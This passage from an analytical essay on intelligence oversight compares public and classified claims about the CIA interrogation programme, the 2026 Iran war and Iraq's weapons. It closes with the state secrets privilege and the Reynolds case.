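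The study found all 20 examples wrong in fundamental respects. In some, the success was unconnected to anything a detainee said during or after the harsh methods. In the others, the agency already had the information or could have got it from another source. For example, the CIA had credited the methods with identifying Jose Padilla, whom it suspected of planning a radioactive bomb attack. According to the cables, a detainee named Abu Zubaydah described Padilla to FBI agents in April 2002, and the CIA began waterboarding Abu Zubaydah that August. The CIA replied that by April he had already undergone sleep deprivation, which it later classed as one of the methods.

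The study also found that the CIA had held at least 119 people, at least 26 of whom did not meet the agency's own standard for detention, and had repeatedly given its overseers inaccurate information.

The committee's staff struggled throughout to get access to the records. Under an agreement with Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, they worked in a building the agency had leased, on a computer network it had set up. In 2010 CIA personnel removed about 900 documents that staff could already read. The agency also withheld about 9,400 others while the White House considered whether to claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep certain communications from Congress. The worst fight was over an internal CIA review, prepared for Panetta, that staff found on the network. Senator Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, said the review's findings matched important parts of the committee's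 study that the CIA was officially disputing. Staff took a printed portion of the review to the Senate. In January 2014 the CIA's director, John Brennan, told Feinstein that agency personnel had searched the staff's side of the network, and the CIA's acting general counsel reported the staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime. The agency's inspector general later found that five CIA employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files. Brennan apologised, a review board he had appointed recommended no discipline, and the Justice Department prosecuted nobody on either side.

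In its formal reply of June 2013, the CIA admitted that it had been unprepared to run a detention programme and that some of its statements had been inaccurate or imprecise. It denied misleading anyone systematically. It maintained that detainees who underwent the methods had supplied valuable intelligence, but said nobody could ever know whether other methods would have obtained it. That concession weakens the original defence, because the CIA had told the Justice Department that the intelligence was otherwise unavailable, which it could not have known.

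A fairer complaint was that staff had not interviewed any CIA officers. A criminal inquiry was under way for much of the study, and staff used records of the inspector general's earlier interviews. Documents alone can miss what officers knew but did not write down. The committee's Republicans, who had stopped taking part in 2009, made the same criticism and disputed many of the conclusions. The committee adopted the study in December 2012 by 9 votes to 6, with one Republican in favour, and released a summary two years later. The full text, more than 6,700 pages, stayed classified.

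By then the programme had been over for years, so the study could not have stopped it. The study did contribute to a 2015 law that limits interrogators throughout the government to methods in the Army's published manual. Rockefeller had no means of testing what officials told him in his briefing, whereas Feinstein's staff could check the CIA's claims against its own cables.

### The Iran war and the "imminent" threat

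On February 24, 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave the Gang of Eight a classified briefing on Iran at the White House. Townhall's *Lawmakers Grappling With Potential Iran Airstrikes* (2026) reported that the briefing centred on Iran's efforts to rebuild its nuclear programme. Four days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump said in a video that he was "eliminating imminent threats from the Iranian regime", and officials told reporters that Iran might have been about to strike American forces pre-emptively.

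Officials gave a different account in private the next day, when Pentagon briefers spent more than 90 minutes with Republican and Democratic staff from several national security committees. Two people familiar with the sessions told Reuters, in a report published by Newsmax, that the briefers acknowledged having no intelligence that Iran planned to attack US forces first. The briefers still described Iran's missiles and allied militias as an imminent threat to American interests.

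Accounts also differed on what the Gang of Eight had heard before the war. The Hindustan Times' *Trump’s Case for War with Iran Faces Growing Scrutiny*, a Wall Street Journal report, says officials had briefed the group on a possible Iranian attack. Democratic lawmakers and aides said the briefers had described a counterstrike that Iran might launch at American bases if Israel attacked first. By March 1 officials had stopped claiming that Iran would have attacked unprovoked. On March 2 Rubio publicly gave the Democrats' version, saying the government knew that Israel was going to attack and that this would bring an attack on American forces. The next day Trump told reporters that the Iranians "were going to attack first".

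Rubio and other senior officials briefed congressional leaders again on March 2. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, called the war "a defensive operation", while Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said nobody had proved an imminent threat to American interests. Jewish Insider's *Congressional leaders split over whether U.S. faced imminent threat from Iran* correctly presents these as opposite conclusions, but the two men largely agreed about the facts. Both said Israel had driven the timing, and Johnson argued that American forces would have suffered worse losses if they had waited for Iran to retaliate. Warner thought a threat to Israel should not count as an imminent threat to the United States.

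Another Republican attributed the disagreement to the meaning of "imminent". In Fox News' *Trump admin warned lawmakers Israel was 'determined to act'*, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that as a soldier he would consider an enemy machine-gun nest an imminent threat, whereas Democrats would wait until it was firing. The public could have judged that kind of dispute without a security clearance if the administration had set out its reasoning consistently. But Mast also said the evidence went beyond what was public "to what I can't get into". Talking Points Memo's *Dems Who Have Been Briefed On Iran Say They’ve Still Not Seen* (2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, who had attended two briefings, said he had seen "zero evidence" of an imminent attack on the United States. Outsiders cannot tell whether Mast was referring to evidence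 Jeffries had not seen or was reading the same evidence more generously.

*War on Iran* (Saeedi, 2026) collects Democratic senators' reactions to the March 3 briefings for all senators and all representatives. Brian Schatz said the session had done nothing to clear up the administration's shifting justifications, and Chris Murphy predicted an open-ended war. In October, after another classified briefing, Murphy called the administration's plan for renewed attacks "insane", according to Common Dreams' *‘Their Plan Is Insane’*. Asked to elaborate, he referred to press reports about possible targets and gave no details from the briefing, so listeners had to decide how far to trust him.

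### What a public hearing added

The Senate Intelligence Committee questioned the heads of the intelligence agencies in public on March 18, under penalty of perjury. Blake (2026), in *Takeaways from intelligence officials’ testimony amid war with Iran*, compared their testimony with what the White House had said:

- Trump had said Iran was starting its nuclear programme "all over" after American strikes in June 2025. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, wrote in her prepared statement that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort since to rebuild its enrichment capability.
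- Trump had said Iran was building missiles that would "soon" reach the United States. Gabbard's statement said Iran could use its existing technology to begin developing a viable intercontinental missile before 2035, if it chose to. The committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, cited estimates as short as six months. John Ratcliffe, by then director of the CIA, shared his concern but would not give a date.
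- The White House had cited an "imminent nuclear threat". Gabbard would not say whether the agencies agreed, because in her view only the president could determine what was imminent.

Gabbard left the passage about enrichment out of her spoken remarks, saying she was short of time. TRT World's *Senators grill Gabbard* quotes Warner's reply that she had omitted "the parts that contradict the president". She confirmed the assessment when Senator Jon Ossoff read it back to her. She also said Iran still intended to rebuild, which may be part of what the administration had in mind.

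Her answer about imminence gave the committee no analytical judgment to test. Agencies can estimate whether Iran is preparing an attack and how soon it could launch one, whether or not the president calls the threat imminent. If they leave the conclusion entirely to him, a committee can check the facts but has nobody to ask whether those facts support his conclusion.

Witnesses also deferred questions to the closed session that followed. When Republican Senator Jerry Moran asked how the war would affect military supplies for Ukraine, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said he could be more specific in that session. Moran objected that supply problems were not classified and that Pentagon officials testified about them in every hearing he attended, according to CBS News' *Gabbard says Iranian regime is "intact but largely degraded" at Senate hearing* (2026).

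The committee pressed Gabbard on whether she had told Trump before the war that Iran might attack its Gulf neighbours. She declined to say in public, citing "internal conversations". The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz* relayed an August report in the Wall Street Journal that Trump had received warnings of regional attacks and heavy casualties from intelligence and senior officials. The senators may have learned this in the closed session, but the public learned it from a newspaper five months later. If the report is right, the analysts had done their job. O'Neill (2026) also takes this view in *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure*, and blames the president's decisions.

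### Whether oversight repays a legislator's effort

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) that intelligence oversight is weak mainly because legislators gain little from it. Most voters do not ask about it, few interest groups lobby for it, and a member who spends years learning how satellites or informants work cannot tell voters about the results. Congress has also kept the intelligence committees weak. House rules limit how long most members may serve on the intelligence committee, so they tend to leave as they become expert. The intelligence committees authorise spending, but the appropriations committees provide the money, so an agency that loses an argument with one committee can try the other. The members who could change these arrangements often sit on committees that would lose power if they did.

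Her argument explains the general level of effort better than the exceptions. Feinstein's committee kept its study going for more than five years, though the work was unlikely to win its members votes. Congress has also used its control of funding to stop operations, as it did in the winter of 1975–76 when it ended covert aid to factions in Angola's civil war. Reagan's staff evaded the ban on military aid to the contras, but the ban forced them to raise money secretly, which later became a scandal.

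The Iran war also tests Zegart's claim about voters. According to Julia Curlee's essay, which Homeland Security News Wire reprinted as *After Good Faith*, nearly three in four voters told pollsters that the war was a major factor in their vote in November 2026, and Republicans lost both chambers. This is a larger electoral penalty than one would expect from Zegart's argument. But voters had seen fuel prices soar, and nothing suggests that they were judging how well the committees had examined the evidence. A covert operation with no visible cost would probably still attract little attention.

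Congress's formal votes against the war had little effect. The House first passed a resolution to halt it on June 3, according to WTOP News' *House approves war powers resolution to halt military action against Iran* (2026). Both chambers had approved such a measure by June 23, and Trump ignored it. These were concurrent resolutions, which do not go to the president for signature. Administrations of both parties have argued that Congress cannot constitutionally use them to order troops home. The Senate rejected another in November, 51 to 48. Thom Tillis, a Republican who had supported an earlier one, told CBS News that it was "just a statement from Congress" and that he was using the funding process to hold the defence secretary accountable (*Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*).

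Democrats were considering the same approach. Tim Kaine, who had led the Senate campaign for the resolutions, said his party might use its new majority and the government funding negotiations, according to Murray in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran*. Trump could veto a bill that forbids spending on the war, but under the Constitution he cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

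## Comparing the public case for the Iraq war with the secret one

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a secret and a public assessment of Iraq's weapons within days of each other. The Iraq war is therefore an unusually good case for comparing what a government told its citizens with the classified judgments behind it. The secret assessment was a National Intelligence Estimate, which records the agencies' joint judgment on a question, their confidence in it and any dissents. The CIA published the unclassified paper on October 4, and Congress voted to authorise force the following week. Both documents stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and that most analysts believed it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion of March 2003, inspectors found no biological weapons, no substantial stock of chemical ones and no revived nuclear programme.

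The public could not compare the two documents before the war. The White House released the estimate's key judgments in July 2003 but almost nothing else. The National Security Archive (2004), a research group that collects declassified records, asked for the whole estimate and received 93 pages, only 14 of which had any text.

### How to compare the two versions

A reviewer starts with the exact words and date of a public statement, then looks for the classified judgment that the speaker could have relied on that day. The date matters because an official who spoke in August 2002 could not have been summarising an estimate that the agencies finished in October. The reviewer then compares the two, because the public version may sound more certain, leave out a dissent, present something Iraq could do as something it was doing, or add a threat that the classified version does not mention. The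 reviewer also has to examine the sources for the classified judgment, since an official can summarise a bad judgment faithfully and still mislead the public.

The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* is a simple model for part of this comparison. It reprints the declassified American judgments and highlights the words that are missing from the public paper. This shows deletions but not additions. Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller looked for both in the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004). They found that the public paper dropped "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings, which turned an opinion about renewed chemical weapons production, for example, into a statement of fact. It also left out a box of confidence levels, in which the agencies had admitted low confidence about when Saddam Hussein would use his weapons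 and whether he would share them with al-Qaida. And it added a phrase warning that Iraq might use biological weapons "potentially against the US Homeland".

Smaller edits had a similar effect. In the CIA's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the agencies admitted that they had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile before estimating it at 100 to 500 metric tons. The key judgments of the public paper, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), give "a few hundred metric tons" without the admission. The agencies also wrote in the secret version that they were probably seeing only a portion of Iraq's weapons work. The public version accused Iraq of hiding "large portions" of it.

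Some of the changes made Iraq look less dangerous. For instance, the public paper omitted a judgment that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. It also kept one important caveat, though in the discussion rather than the key judgments. There it acknowledged that specific information on many aspects of the programmes was "yet to be uncovered", and attributed this to Iraqi concealment.

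Secrecy can justify some omissions. In *Letter to Senator Graham from CIA Director George J. Tenet*, Tenet told the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee that he did not want to give Saddam a "blueprint" of American intelligence capabilities and shortcomings, or insight into how the agencies expected him to act. Tenet then declassified some of the omitted judgments at the senator's request. His explanation is reasonable for withholding predictions about Saddam's next move, and it partly justifies withholding confidence levels, which can show an enemy where the agencies lack information. But the words "we judge" reveal nothing about sources, and removing them made the claims sound firmer.

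### Four claims beside their classified versions

The table below makes this comparison for four claims. The first three are American, and their classified wording comes from the October estimate. The fourth comes from the dossier that Tony Blair's government published on September 24, 2002. Its classified version is a September 9 assessment by the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which prepares agreed intelligence assessments for British ministers. Most of the post-war findings come from the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons.

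| Claim | Public wording | Classified wording | Dissent or source problem | Found after the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium tubes for enriching uranium | "Most intelligence specialists" thought this was the intended use, "but some" thought the tubes were for conventional weapons | Most agencies saw the tubes and other purchases as "compelling evidence" of a revived enrichment effort | The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the tubes were probably for rockets | Iraq's production of 81-millimetre rockets best explained the tubes |
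| Uranium from Niger | President Bush said Britain had learned that Iraq "recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa" | Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure" uranium, but the agencies could not confirm that it had got any | The State Department's bureau called the claims "highly dubious", and documents describing a deal were forgeries | No evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991 |
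| Mobile biological laboratories | Colin Powell told the UN of "firsthand descriptions of biological weapons factories on wheels and on rails" | "Baghdad has mobile facilities for producing bacterial and toxin BW agents" | Nearly all the information came from one man, who had made it up | No mobile laboratories; two captured trailers were for making hydrogen |
| Weapons ready in 45 minutes | Some weapons were "deployable within 45 minutes of an order to use them" | Munitions could be with military units and ready to fire within 20 to 45 minutes | A third-hand report that did not make clear which munitions it meant | No chemical or biological weapons ready for use |

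The public sentence about the aluminium tubes is close to the classified one, and it showed readers that some specialists disagreed, but not who they were. One dissenter was the Energy Department, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, including its centrifuge specialists. Its experts agreed that Iraq could make centrifuges from the tubes but considered them badly suited to the purpose. The public paper correctly reported that "all intelligence experts" agreed on what the tubes could do, but that did not settle what Iraq wanted them for. Secretary of State Powell was more open about the dispute when he addressed the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003. He acknowledged that some experts thought the tubes were for rockets, then argued against that view, although his own department's intelligence bureau was among the dissenters.

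The intelligence was also poor. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of the report of a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, says that the Army's specialists on conventional weapons told the CIA the tubes would make poor rocket bodies. Two of the specialists later said they had not known the dimensions of a rocket that Iraq already used. The tubes matched those dimensions exactly, and the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. In September 2002 a CIA officer proposed getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused because it had already concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges. When Iraq truthfully said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, treating evidence against their theory as support for it.

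The dissenters were wrong on some points. The Energy Department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because of the reports about African uranium. The Iraq Survey Group was also puzzled that Iraq had sought very precise tubes abroad while accepting cruder local ones for its rockets. It attributed this mainly to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors.

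The Niger uranium claim was not among the estimate's key judgments, and agencies other than the Energy Department gave it little weight. The claim appeared on page 24 and the State Department's objection in an annex on page 84, so a hurried reader could easily have missed the objection. On January 28, 2003, Bush included the claim in his State of the Union address and attributed it to the British government. The British dossier did contain such a claim, but Bush did not tell listeners that part of his own government rejected it.

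The American agencies could have discovered the forgery before the speech. An Italian journalist gave the documents to the US embassy in Rome on October 9, 2002, and the State Department's bureau soon warned that they might be fake. CIA analysts did not obtain copies for several months, and in the meantime they kept answering officials' questions about the deal without mentioning the doubts. The International Atomic Energy Agency identified the papers as forgeries as soon as it received them. One of them gave the date of a meeting as "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday.

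In Britain, by contrast, a 2004 review led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, concluded that the dossier's uranium statement was well founded, because British intelligence had other reports about an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999. The former head of Iraq's enrichment programme later told the Iraq Survey Group that an ambassador had made the visit to invite Niger's president to Baghdad. Both accounts can be right, since Butler judged whether the government had reason to make the claim and the group investigated whether it was true.

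### How one source became a certainty

The claim about mobile laboratories is the clearest example of a public statement that matched a classified judgment for which there was almost no evidence. An Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball had told a foreign intelligence service about the laboratories. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the service passed almost 100 of his reports to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency but would not let the Americans question him directly. In December 2000, analysts attributed his claims to "a single source" and cautioned that they could not confirm them. In October 2001, they judged that Iraq was still producing biological agents. By September 2002, Tenet was telling senators that "we know" Iraq had mobile production units.

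Not enough new evidence had arrived to justify the change in tone. The Defense Intelligence Agency's human intelligence service thought its job was to pass on the source's reports and that it had no duty to check his honesty. It thought analysts could validate him by judging whether his reports were credible. Analysts found the reports credible partly because they were detailed and fitted what the analysts already believed. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that the mobile trailers supposedly took, but the analysts discounted this, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool them.

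Three other people appeared to confirm the story, with one report each. One came through an Iraqi exile group. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but did not recall his report. Analysts used it again in the October estimate, and Powell then relied on it at the UN. Nobody told Powell about this man's record or the growing doubts about Curveball, even though the WMD Commission points out that he was trying to remove questionable material from his speech. The CIA formally withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004.

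Comparing Powell's speech with the estimate line by line would have missed the main problem, because the estimate also stated flatly that the laboratories existed. To find it, a reviewer would have had to count the sources behind the judgment and ask who had checked them.

### The British dossier

The 45-minute claim lost its context in several stages. The original report had reached MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, at third hand, and MI6 came to doubt the chain of sources after the war. The claim probably referred to short-range battlefield munitions, but neither the JIC's assessment nor the dossier explained this, so readers of the dossier could imagine missiles aimed at other countries. Officials on the Defence Intelligence Staff had wanted the passage to begin with "intelligence suggests", but the dossier presented the claim as a judgment.

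The two documents also had different purposes. Butler's committee found that the JIC had written the September 9 assessment partly for military planning, where it makes sense to prepare for the worst. Commanders may need protective equipment against an attack that will probably never come. Citizens deciding whether to support a war need to know how likely the attack is, which they cannot learn from a planning assumption.

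Blair told the House of Commons that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative", but in March 2002 the JIC had called it "sporadic and patchy". According to PBS (2004), Butler's committee concluded that Blair's description might have reinforced an impression of "fuller and firmer intelligence" than existed. RFE/RL (2004) reports that some of the British intelligence had come from untried agents. The committee still found that the dossier's judgments went to, but not beyond, the outer limits of the available intelligence. This verdict was lenient, because the dossier's readers were not told where those limits were.

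### Separating bad intelligence from overstatement

A false public claim may be the fault of the analysts who made the judgment, the agency that prepared the public version, or the politician who used it. In the Iraq case, all three contributed. The claim about mobile laboratories was mainly an intelligence failure. On the aluminum tubes, analysts made the first error, and the public paper then concealed the strength of the dissent.

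The public paper is especially important because the CIA wrote it, not a politician. *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in July 2004, after a year-long investigation, that the CIA had misrepresented the agencies' judgments by removing caveats. The CIA therefore misled members of the public who trusted the paper. Senior officials had less excuse for relying on it, since they could read the classified estimate.

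The committee examined the politicians' own statements in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated* (2008). It concentrated on five major speeches by Bush, Vice President Dick Cheney and Powell, and compared their claims with the intelligence available when they made them. The results varied a good deal from subject to subject:

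- Some false statements were faithful to the intelligence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Verdict mixed on Iraq claims*, Bush's assertion in September 2002 that Iraq "possesses biological and chemical weapons" was largely in line with the agencies' assessments.
- Statements about Iraq's nuclear programme had support from some assessments, but did not convey the disagreements among the agencies.
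- Suggestions that Iraq and al-Qaida were partners had no adequate support. Nor did Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's claim that Iraq had underground weapons facilities too deep for conventional airstrikes.
- Available intelligence contradicted statements by Bush and Cheney that Saddam was prepared to give such weapons to terrorists for attacks on the United States.

Rockefeller (2008), in *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, summarised these findings for the Senate as the committee's chairman. He also said that analysts had warned before the war that an invasion could destabilise Iraq and give al-Qaida an opportunity, but that Bush and Cheney did not reflect those concerns in their public statements about what would follow. Bad intelligence therefore cannot explain all of the public case.

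Rockefeller also complained about selective declassification. The administration could release a secret report that supported its policy, while anyone who leaked a conflicting report risked prosecution. The overall picture could be wrong even if each published item was accurate, so a reviewer has to check the intelligence officials used and look for relevant intelligence they left out.

### What each inquiry could ask

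Five major inquiries examined this record in the United States and Britain. Their mandates largely determined whom they could criticise.

| Inquiry | Duration | Mandate and access | Outside its remit | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee, first phase | June 2003 to July 2004 | Quality of the agencies' work; their documents and analysts, but not the President's Daily Brief | How officials used the intelligence, which the committee left for a second phase | Added to pressure for the intelligence reform law of December 2004 |
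| Silberman–Robb commission | February 2004 to March 2005 | Why the agencies were wrong; their documents, articles from the President's Daily Brief and hundreds of interviews | How policymakers used the assessments | Bush accepted most of its 74 recommendations |
| Butler review | February to July 2004 | Accuracy and use of British intelligence; secret reports and JIC assessments | The political decision to go to war | Tighter checks on sources and assessments; no individual blamed |
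| Senate committee, second phase | February 2004 to June 2008 | Officials' statements compared with the intelligence, among other topics | Members of Congress's statements; the committee also declined to judge officials' motives | No prosecutions |
| Chilcot inquiry | June 2009 to July 2016 | British policy on Iraq from 2001 to 2009; secret papers and Blair's notes to Bush | It could not rule on whether the war was legal | Severe criticism, but no legal penalties |

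The Silberman–Robb commission could read everything the intelligence agencies had used to reach their judgments, as well as the relevant articles from the President's Daily Brief, the short intelligence summary the president receives each morning. It found that the daily articles had the same flaws as the estimate, and sometimes worse ones. Their headlines left no room for doubt, and a series of articles on one topic could look like independent confirmation when all the reports came from the same source. But Bush, who had created the commission, had not authorised it to investigate how he and his advisers used the intelligence.

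The Senate Intelligence Committee could compare the administration's public case for war with the secret intelligence, but its members disagreed over whether it should. According to Arms Control Today's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, Democrats wanted to test the administration's statements, while Republicans wanted to focus on the quality of the intelligence. The committee agreed to a second phase in February 2004. Rockefeller (2006), in *Intelligence Committee Phase II Report*, announced the release of two of the phase's five sections in September 2006. The section on public statements was not released until June 2008, after Democrats had gained control of the Senate. The committee approved it by 10 votes to 5.

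The order in which these reports appeared favoured the administration. When Bush ran for re-election in November 2004, voters could read 511 pages on the agencies' mistakes but no official comparison of his statements with the intelligence. When the comparison came out, he had less than eight months left in office.

Butler's committee compared the published dossier with the secret assessments and reported in just over five months. The Liberal Democrats had refused to take part because they considered its terms of reference too narrow, according to the Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004). Sir John Chilcot, who sat on Butler's committee, later led a much wider inquiry into the decision to go to war and the occupation that followed. His inquiry could not compel witnesses to appear or to testify under oath, and it negotiated with the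 government for years over which documents it could publish. Nine years after Blair left office, it concluded that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty.

Few of those responsible suffered professionally. Tenet resigned in the summer of 2004, citing his family, and received the Presidential Medal of Freedom that December. John Scarlett, who chaired the JIC when it approved the dossier, became head of MI6, and Butler's committee expressly supported the appointment. *What the Butler Committee Saw* quotes Butler's explanation that there was "no single individual to blame" because the work had been a collective operation. Agencies do make these judgments collectively, but if that excuses everyone involved, an inquiry can explain a failure without holding anyone accountable.

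US Senator Ron Wyden questioned whether Rumsfeld had told Congress the truth about underground weapons. Wyden did not call for a prosecution, according to 6abc's *White House misused intelligence*, and none followed. Proving that Rumsfeld lied would have required evidence of what he believed, but the committee had examined only whether the intelligence supported his words.

### Whether officials pressured the analysts

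The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the assessments of Iraq's weapons programmes. Every analyst it asked denied having changed a judgment for political reasons. In 2004, the Senate committee reached a similar conclusion about the weapons judgments. But Rockefeller told the Senate in 2008 that administration officials had pressed analysts to support a connection between Iraq and the terrorists responsible for September 11.

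These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different subjects. The commission wrote about weapons, where analysts already held views that suited the administration. On terrorism, the CIA would not endorse the connection officials wanted between Iraq and the September 11 attacks. A policy office in the Pentagon then produced its own analysis and presented it to senior policymakers, which the Defense Department's inspector general later called inappropriate. If officials push only where analysts disagree with them, an inquiry that looks only at areas of agreement will find little pressure.

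Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, thinks the weapons intelligence was politicised too. He points to a July 2002 draft of the CIA's public paper, which predates the estimate the paper supposedly summarised, so officials were preparing a public case before the agencies had finished their formal analysis. This does not show that anyone told an analyst what to conclude, and the agencies had believed in Iraqi weapons long before the draft was written.

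The commission's own evidence suggests a less direct kind of influence. The Energy Department had rejected the main evidence for a nuclear programme but agreed that the programme existed. A former senior intelligence officer told the commission that this position had "made sense politically but not substantively". The department's own analyst denied any political pressure, then conceded that "DOE didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting". An analyst who anticipates what superiors want may never receive an instruction, and can truthfully say so. The commission also acknowledged that the climate had discouraged scepticism. Its finding is persuasive about direct orders, but its interviews cannot rule out this subtler influence, because analysts who described it would have been admitting to poor professional conduct.

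Neither Butler nor Chilcot found that Blair's office had improperly altered the dossier's intelligence. Butler's committee did criticise making the JIC responsible for a document the government was using to win public support. It recommended that future JIC chairmen be people with nothing more to gain from ministers, probably in their last job.

### What intelligence agencies changed

Congress passed a broad intelligence reform law in December 2004, partly in response to September 11 and partly in response to Iraq. In 2007 the director of national intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis across US intelligence agencies. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternative explanations.

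For National Intelligence Estimates, the heads of the agencies that collect intelligence must also submit formal assessments of the sources behind the most important judgments. The Defense Intelligence Agency could no longer merely pass on a crucial source's reports, as it did with Curveball, because its director would have to describe the source's strengths and weaknesses to the other agencies. The rule still depends on the director's staff having checked the source.

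The requirement to state confidence was less new. The 2002 estimate already had confidence levels, and the agencies were highly confident that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. Readers needed a better explanation of what that confidence was based on. Estimates now explain their terms, and a 2015 version of the directive gives numerical ranges for words of probability, such as 55 to 80 percent for "likely". Analysts must keep this probability separate from their confidence in the evidence, because an event can be judged likely from very weak reports. Numerical ranges also make it possible to check later how often such predictions come true, although the public can rarely do so while the estimates remain secret.

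The agencies had recorded dissent in 2002 too, but it could be hard to find, and the CIA left most of it out of the public paper. The agencies did better in December 2007, when they published the key judgments of an estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. They had high confidence that Iran had halted its work on nuclear weapons in 2003, which contradicted their own assessment of two years earlier and embarrassed an administration that was warning about Iran. The published text included the confidence levels and disclosed that two participants, including the Energy Department, were less sure that the entire weapons programme had stopped. Critics complained that many readers missed a footnote explaining that "nuclear weapons program" did not include Iran's declared uranium enrichment.

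Research on the methods is less encouraging. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, a common form of alternative analysis, analysts list several explanations and look for evidence against each. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested this method in 2019 by randomly assigning 50 intelligence analysts to use it or work without it. Those trained in it did not follow all the steps. The researchers found mixed evidence that it reduced the tendency to favour an existing belief, and some signs that it made judgments less consistent and less accurate. The same year, a team led by Alexandru Marcoci asked people to rate reports against the American standards. Individual raters were unreliable, and the team recommended combining several people's ratings.

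Neither experiment measured whether national estimates have become more accurate, and the 2007 Iran estimate is a single favourable case. The new requirements make it easier to find out why a judgment was wrong, which helps overseers even if the judgments are no better. The requirements apply to analysts, not to the politicians who quote them, but legislators can use a published assessment to challenge a politician's claims, as they did with Gabbard's written statement at the 2026 hearing on Iran.

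## Challenging a secrecy claim in court

A court can order the government to pay someone it has harmed, which none of the Iraq inquiries could do. It can also demand documents and testimony. But when the evidence is classified, the government may ask the judge to keep it out of the case. The judge must then first decide whether the evidence has to stay secret, and some suits end there, without a ruling on whether the government acted lawfully.

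### Secret subjects and secret evidence

American courts use two rules for lawsuits that involve state secrets. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022), a Congressional Research Service report, traces both. The older rule bars a suit whose subject is a secret, and it comes from *Totten v. United States* (1876). The estate of William Lloyd claimed that President Lincoln had hired him to spy on the Confederacy and that the government still owed him money. The Supreme Court dismissed the claim because both sides to such a contract had agreed to keep it secret, and a lawsuit would reveal it. In 2005 the Court applied the same rule to a couple who said they had spied for the CIA during the Cold War and that the agency had stopped providing the support it promised them.

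The newer rule is the state secrets privilege in its usual form, which the Court set out in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953. It removes particular pieces of evidence and in principle lets the rest of the suit continue. Under *Totten*, a judge needs to know only what the suit is about. Under *Reynolds*, the judge has to examine the government's claim:

1. The head of the department that controls the information must claim the privilege formally, after considering the matter personally. Only the government can claim it. A private company's trade secrets have separate and weaker protection.
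2. The judge asks whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose something that should stay secret for the sake of national security. The government has to satisfy the judge of this, but it may do so with written declarations and the circumstances of the case.
3. The judge probes harder the more the other side needs the evidence. If that side could make its case another way, the judge may accept the government's description of the documents.
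4. If the judge still has doubts, the government may have to produce the evidence for in camera review, in which the judge reads it privately. A judge who is already satisfied should not insist on seeing it.

If the judge upholds the claim, the privilege is absolute, and even a litigant who cannot win without the evidence will not get it. The litigant's need affects only how carefully the judge checks the claim.

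The formal claim is supposed to stop officials from using the privilege lightly, but Elsea and Liu observe that a department head can easily meet the requirement in writing. In a 1979 patent case about a cryptographic device, an appeals court excused the government from making a formal claim because it thought the formality would achieve little. Some judges try to separate the secret parts of a document and release the rest, while others accept the "mosaic" argument that harmless-looking facts can together reveal a secret and that judges are poorly placed to see how.

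### The accident report in Reynolds

On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia. Nine of the thirteen people aboard died, including three civilians whose widows sued the government. The widows asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the surviving crew. The trial judge ordered the Air Force to let him read the documents privately so he could decide whether they contained secrets. When the Air Force refused, he ruled for the widows on negligence. An appeals court upheld his ruling.

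The Supreme Court reversed that decision 6 to 3 in 1953, without reading the report. The secretary of the Air Force had claimed the privilege and said the aircraft was on a "highly secret mission". The majority thought this created a reasonable danger that the report discussed the secret equipment. It also thought the widows needed the report less because the Air Force had offered to let them question the surviving crew. The widows then settled for about three-quarters of what the trial court had awarded.

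The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s. In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, who was a baby when her father died in the crash, found it on the internet. The report described an engine fire and said the Air Force had not made modifications that its own technical orders required. It mentioned that the flight involved electronic equipment but did not explain how the equipment worked. The families concluded that the Air Force had concealed its own negligence and deceived the Supreme Court.

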